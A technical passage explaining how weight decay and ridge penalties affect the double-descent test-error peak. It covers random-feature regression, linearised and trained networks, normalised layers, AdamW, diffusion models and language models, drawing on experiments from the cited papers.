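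The two groups of eigenvalues come from different parts of each feature. For a standard Gaussian z, ReLU(z) equals 0.40 + 0.5z plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and has variance 0.09. The features' linear parts together vary in only p directions, which give the p large eigenvalues. In a large system, the remainders behave like independent noise in each feature, so they spread over all d directions and produce the same crowding of eigenvalues near zero as independent inputs.

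In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) derived the exact test error of this model as n, d and p grow in fixed proportions. They also found that linear regression on Gaussian features has the same limiting error, which gives the intuition about remainders a rigorous basis.

### Two penalties, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³

In their first example, the labels are a noiseless linear function of the raw inputs with r² = 1, and there are three samples per input dimension. They plotted the test error against the number of features for λ = 10⁻³ and for λ = 10⁻⁸, which they used in place of zero to keep the computation stable. Their simulations, averaged over 20 runs, agreed closely with the theory. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) reproduce both curves in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* to show how the peak depends on the penalty.

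The penalty in these plots is scaled by d/p, so at d = n the value 10⁻³ corresponds to λ = 0.003 in the convention used here. The κ formula for correlated inputs, applied to the equivalent Gaussian model, gives these large-size test errors:

| Features per sample (d/n) | Test error, penalty 10⁻⁸ | Test error, penalty 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.87 | 1.28 | 0.63 |
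| 1 | about 150 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

Predicting zero for every input gives an error of 1. The larger penalty removes nearly all of the peak, leaving a low hump just before the threshold, and hardly changes the error far from the threshold on either side.

At d = n, the best penalty is about 0.025 on the same scale and lowers the error to 0.26. A model with twice as many features and almost no decay still does better, with an error of 0.17. In isotropic linear regression, where the model contains every relevant feature, the lowest risk lay below the threshold. Here the features can only approximate the true relationship, each additional one improves the approximation, and the largest model is best. Mei and Montanari found the same for every noise level they plotted.

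The labels in this example have no noise, so the whole peak comes from the part of the signal that the features don't capture. Mei and Montanari redraw only the label noise to compute the variance, so they count this error as bias. They report that both the bias and the variance diverge at the threshold.

They also plotted the error with ten samples per raw input for several penalties. With the best λ at each size, the error falls with every added feature. For very wide models, the best λ is positive when the labels are noisy and shrinks to zero once the signal-to-noise ratio passes a critical value. This happens because the remainders add up to a built-in ridge of about 0.09d/n on the linear part of the signal. At ten features per sample that is 0.9. In the first example, with three samples per raw input, the built-in ridge is about 30 times the explicit λ for a penalty of 10⁻³ and about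 three million times the one for 10⁻⁸.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari also prove that when the number of samples n and the number of features d are far apart, the test error is the larger of the error with n samples and unlimited features and the error with d features and unlimited samples. Neither of these errors has a peak, so the peak occurs only in models where the two counts are comparable.

### Fashion-MNIST

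Nakkiran and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of clothing in ten classes. They encoded each class as a one-hot vector and fitted ridge regression to random ReLU features. In one series they fixed 500 features and varied the number of images, and in the other they fixed 500 images and varied the number of features.

With too little decay, the share of misclassified test images rose to a peak in both series, but with the best λ it never rose. A single λ also seemed to be best at every sample size. The loss in these experiments sums the squared errors, so a fixed λ there is a constant nλ in the convention used here. The theory predicts a constant best nλ of dσ²/r² for isotropic inputs, but not for correlated features like these. In the same paper's 30-dimensional example with correlated inputs, the best value changed with n.

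### A trained network near one set of weights

Training the first layer as well makes the output a nonlinear function of the weights, and least squares no longer has a closed solution. The standard way to recover one is to look only at small changes in the weights. Write f(x; w) for the output and w₀ for some reference weights. Then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (w − w₀)·∇f(x; w₀)

where ∇f is the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each weight. This is a linear regression. Its unknowns are the weight changes, its labels are what the reference network still gets wrong, and its data matrix is the Jacobian J, whose row for each sample is that sample's ∇f. For the linearised model, JᵀJ/n is the Hessian, and the explanation applies with J in place of X.

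When is the approximation good enough? Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a sufficient condition. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the closest solution of the linearised problem, and σ_min the smallest singular value of J. A perfect fit then exists near that solution if J changes, per unit of movement in the weights, by no more than

σ_min/(4D)

Near the interpolation threshold, σ_min is very small and D is large, so the condition is hardest to meet where the peak occurs. The linear approximation is most reliable for very wide networks, which are far past the threshold.

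Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero, whereas ridge regression on the linearised problem would pull them towards w₀. Both add λ to every eigenvalue of JᵀJ/n, so they have the same effect on label noise but different biases.

Krogh and Hertz made a version of this argument in 1991. They expanded the network's output around weights that fit the training data exactly. In a nonlinear network, the valley of exact solutions is probably curved, and there may be several valleys. A small decay picks the shortest weight vector in whichever valley training has reached. Krogh and Hertz couldn't prove that this choice is best in general, so they appealed to Ockham's razor. If the label errors are small, the linear calculation carries over, with the same formula for the best λ. This restriction matters because near the threshold even small label errors can move the weights a long way.

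Krogh and Hertz tested weight decay on NetTalk, the task of learning to pronounce English text from a window of seven letters. They trained a network with 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights on between 400 and 5,000 words for 300 passes, then tested it on 1,000 other words. A decay of λ = 0.00008 clearly lowered the squared test error and, by less, the share of wrong phonemes. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave much the same results.

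The experiment shows that decay can help a nonlinear network, but it gives little evidence about the peak. Each letter position in a word gives 26 target values, so even 400 words supply more than 10,000 targets. By that count, every training set had more targets than the network had weights.

### A Hessian that moves with the weights

The full Hessian of a network has a part that the linear approximation leaves out. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, write it out for squared loss. With the averaging used here it is

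H = JᵀJ/n + (1/n) × sum over samples of (f(x_i) − y_i)∇²f(x_i)

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ/n are never negative, like those of XᵀX/n. The other part multiplies the network's own curvature by the training errors, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. It vanishes when the network fits every label exactly, so at a perfect fit H equals JᵀJ/n.

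In linear regression, any positive λ makes every eigenvalue of H positive, but this can fail in a neural network. Suppose a network with two weights has output w₁w₂ and is trained on one sample with label 1. At w = (0, 0) the Jacobian is zero, and the eigenvalues of H are 1 and −1. Adding λ = 0.1 makes them 1.1 and −0.9, so the loss still curves downwards in one direction.

At the exact fit (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 moves the minimum to about (0.95, 0.95), where the penalised loss has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, not the 2.1 and 0.1 that adding λ to each would give. The steep direction loses curvature, while the flat one gains twice λ. The extra 0.1 in the flat direction comes from the training error that remains under weight decay, and in another network that term could be negative. The eigenvalues can't be negative at a minimum of the penalised loss, but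 they can fall below λ, so the limit of 1/(4λ) on the noise factor is no longer guaranteed.

Saether and colleagues found that weight decay can lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue by much more than the simple shift predicts. During full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, a network's largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to a limit of about 2/η and then hover there. The simple shift predicts that weight decay lowers this limit to 2/η − λ. When they trained a fully connected ReLU network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the eigenvalue settled at about 80 instead of the predicted 99.98. In convolutional networks they found no such drop, and decay mainly damped the oscillations around the limit.

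So a λ of 0.02 can lower the largest eigenvalue by about 20, because it changes the weights that training reaches. The experiments don't cover the smallest eigenvalues, which matter for the peak, so they don't show whether decay also moves those by much more than λ.

*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* comes closest to a general result about small eigenvalues. It derives a lower bound on the test error of any finite-width network under the usual loss functions, and the bound is inversely related to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian at the trained weights. When this lower bound diverges, the test error must be large. Earlier work on least squares had a similar upper bound, which can't explain a peak because the error can be small even when an upper bound diverges. The derivation of the lower bound relies on influence functions, which estimate how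 the fitted weights would change if one sample were missing and, like the linearisation above, are a local approximation.

Existing theory of weight decay in trained networks mostly covers the region past the peak. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, prove for a broad class of networks that gradient descent with a small enough decay gets close to a perfect fit. They also give conditions under which the test error improves long after the training error is small. But they assume that one layer has more parameters than the whole training set has target values, so their results don't apply at the threshold.

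### Peaks in trained networks

Advani and Saxe compared networks with frozen and trained first layers. They generated 300 noisy samples from a random ReLU network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units, with equal signal and noise, and fitted networks of many sizes to them without weight decay. With the first layer frozen, the harm from long training peaked at about 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of samples. When they varied the noise, the peak grew roughly in proportion to the noise variance, as it does in linear regression.

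When both layers are trained, each hidden unit adds 16 weights, so the network reaches 300 weights at about 19 units. The peak moved to that size. The test error there was still much larger than at other sizes, but it levelled off during training, whereas it kept growing when the first layer was frozen. One possible reason is that a nonlinear network's Jacobian can change as its weights move, so the weights need not keep moving along a single flat direction.

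Stopping training at the best moment removed the peak both when the first layer was frozen and when both layers were trained, and test error then kept falling as the network grew. With the first layer frozen, the best network was the largest one tested, with 16,326 hidden units. Without early stopping, the best size was about 60 hidden units with a frozen first layer and about 5 with both layers trained.

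They repeated the comparison on 1,024 handwritten 7s and 9s from MNIST and found the same pattern with a weaker peak. These runs lasted 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 75,000 or more in the other experiments, so the flattest directions had less time to pick up noise. The peak is also hard to locate when both layers are trained, because each hidden unit has 785 weights, so counting parameters puts the threshold between one and two units.

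Nakkiran and colleagues tested weight decay on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained five-layer convolutional networks, whose four convolutional layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and varied both k and the strength of the decay. Each network trained for 10⁶ gradient steps. They chose this setting because the peak appears there without any artificially wrong labels.

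Networks with too little or no weight decay had a clear peak in test error as k grew. With the best λ for each width, the error was largely monotonic. No single λ was best for every width, so a fixed λ can be too small for some networks and too large for others. Large values of λ made training unstable, so each network was evaluated at the step with the lowest training loss among the last 5,000.

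The result supports the practical advice from linear regression that a peak is a sign of too little regularisation and that λ needs tuning at each size. It is weaker evidence for the eigenvalue explanation, since the experiment measured errors and not Hessians. These networks also minimise a different loss, cross-entropy, which falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers this loss further, so without decay no finite weights minimise it. Weight decay creates a finite minimum, which is a larger change than lifting a few small eigenvalues. Nakkiran and colleagues leave a proof for nonlinear models as an open problem.

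### Normalised layers

Many networks rescale the outputs of a layer to a standard size before passing them on. Batch normalisation, for example, uses the mean and variance of each output over a batch of samples. If normalisation directly follows a layer, doubling all of that layer's weights doesn't change the network's predictions.

Weight decay then no longer favours one function over another. The predictions depend only on the direction of w, so shrinking w can make the penalty (λ/2)|w|² as small as we like without changing the training loss. Decay instead changes the effective step size, because an update of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one.

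The size of this effect follows from the steady state in which decay shrinks the weights as fast as the updates lengthen them. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* derives it for updates that are independent of the current weights and have a constant average squared length C. With learning rate η, the squared length of the weights settles at about

ηC/(2λ)

Each step moves the weights by about η√C, which turns them through an angle of about √(2ηλ). At η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, a typical setting for image models, the angle is 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees. Doubling λ changes the angle as much as doubling the learning rate η. The calculation has no term like an eigenvalue plus λ.

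How far the geometric account of weight decay applies depends on the architecture. In the language-model architecture Llama 3, most layers aren't immediately followed by normalisation. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* tests whether the turning of the weights matters in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After each step, the modified optimiser removed the growth in the weights' length caused by the part of the update perpendicular to them. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, was 77.15% with this change and 77.45% without it. The paper concludes that the geometric account is doubtful for such models in general.

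The account does apply to the CIFAR-100 networks. Batch normalisation follows each of their convolutions, so only the length of the final layer's weights directly affects the predictions. Tuned decay still flattened the peak, perhaps partly through its effect on the step size.

### AdamW

Adam's division of each step by the recent size of the gradients distorts a ridge penalty, so AdamW applies weight decay outside this division. In a simplified form, the update for weight j is

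w_j ← w_j − η(λw_j + m_j/√v_j)

where m_j is a running average of the gradient and v_j a running average of its square.

We can read off what AdamW settles on by setting the average update to zero. The gradient g_j of the training loss must then satisfy, approximately,

g_j = −λ√v_j w_j

At the minimum of ridge regression, the gradient of the training loss with respect to each weight is g_j = −λw_j. AdamW divides the gradient by √v_j but does not rescale the decay, so it resembles a ridge penalty with a separate strength λ√v_j for each weight. If a weight's gradients are typically about 0.001 in size, a decay of 0.1 acts on it like a ridge penalty of 0.0001.

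For linear regression this means adding a different positive number to each diagonal entry of S, which raises every eigenvalue by at least the smallest of those numbers. The flat directions still gain curvature, so the explanation still roughly holds. But the numbers depend on the gradients, which shrink as the model gets closer to fitting every label. The penalty may therefore fade during training at the threshold, where the model can just fit every label. This means that large values of λ in AdamW, such as 0.1, are not comparable with λ in the linear regression formulas, where 0.1 is ten per cent of the average curvature.

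### Diffusion models

Diffusion models learn by regression, so a peak might appear in them too. During training, the network learns to predict random noise that has been added to an image. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) gave each of n images m fixed noise patterns and trained a random-feature model with d features per output. The test loss peaked at d = nm, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of values to predict, but it started to rise much earlier, at about d = n.

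They found a similar peak in U-Nets, the convolutional networks that image generators often use, trained on 32-by-32 grey photographs of faces. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters. For 2,048 images with 8 noise patterns each, parameter counting predicts a threshold of about 17 million parameters, and the peaks were roughly where this method predicts.

After the peak, the test loss fell only to a plateau above its earlier minimum, most clearly for images with little added noise. In the random-feature model, the variance falls past the threshold, as in linear regression, but the bias starts to grow before the peak and keeps growing. The best possible predictor of the noise on the training images has memorised those images, and a large enough model gets close to it. Choosing a different exact fit can't fix this, because memorising the images is what minimises the objective.

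In the random-feature theory, the test loss falls steadily with the number of features when the ridge penalty is tuned for each size. The U-Nets had no explicit penalty, but early stopping, another form of regularisation, removed the peak from their test loss and gave the largest networks the lowest loss. A separate measure of image quality still showed double descent after early stopping. Urfin and colleagues suspect that the test loss is an imperfect guide to quality, and that choosing the stopping time by image quality would remove that peak too.

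In ordinary training a diffusion model sees fresh noise on every pass, so m is in the thousands and the threshold lies at very large model sizes. Models used in practice are therefore on the rising part of the curve and never reach the peak. Ridge still helps there, mainly by preventing memorisation and only partly by the mechanism that removes the peak in linear regression.

### Language models

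The evidence for a peak in language models comes from small experiments. In 2019, Nakkiran and co-workers trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to translate between languages using a few thousand sentence pairs. The test loss peaked as the models grew, and at some sizes, models trained on more sentences did worse.

Large language models train under very different conditions. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (word pieces), or 20 per parameter. In linear regression with 20 samples per parameter, label noise adds only about 5% of σ² to the test error. Parameter counting is crude for networks, but such a model also trains on most of its text only once and never comes close to predicting every token correctly, so it doesn't reach an interpolation threshold. No published comparison of model sizes at that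 scale seems to have shown a test-error peak.

Fine-tuning is different because it often adjusts millions or billions of weights on a few thousand examples, which by the same count puts those models far past the threshold. A peak would be most likely in between, for example when someone trains a small number of added weights on a similar number of examples. The advice to tune the decay at each size should carry over most directly to that case.
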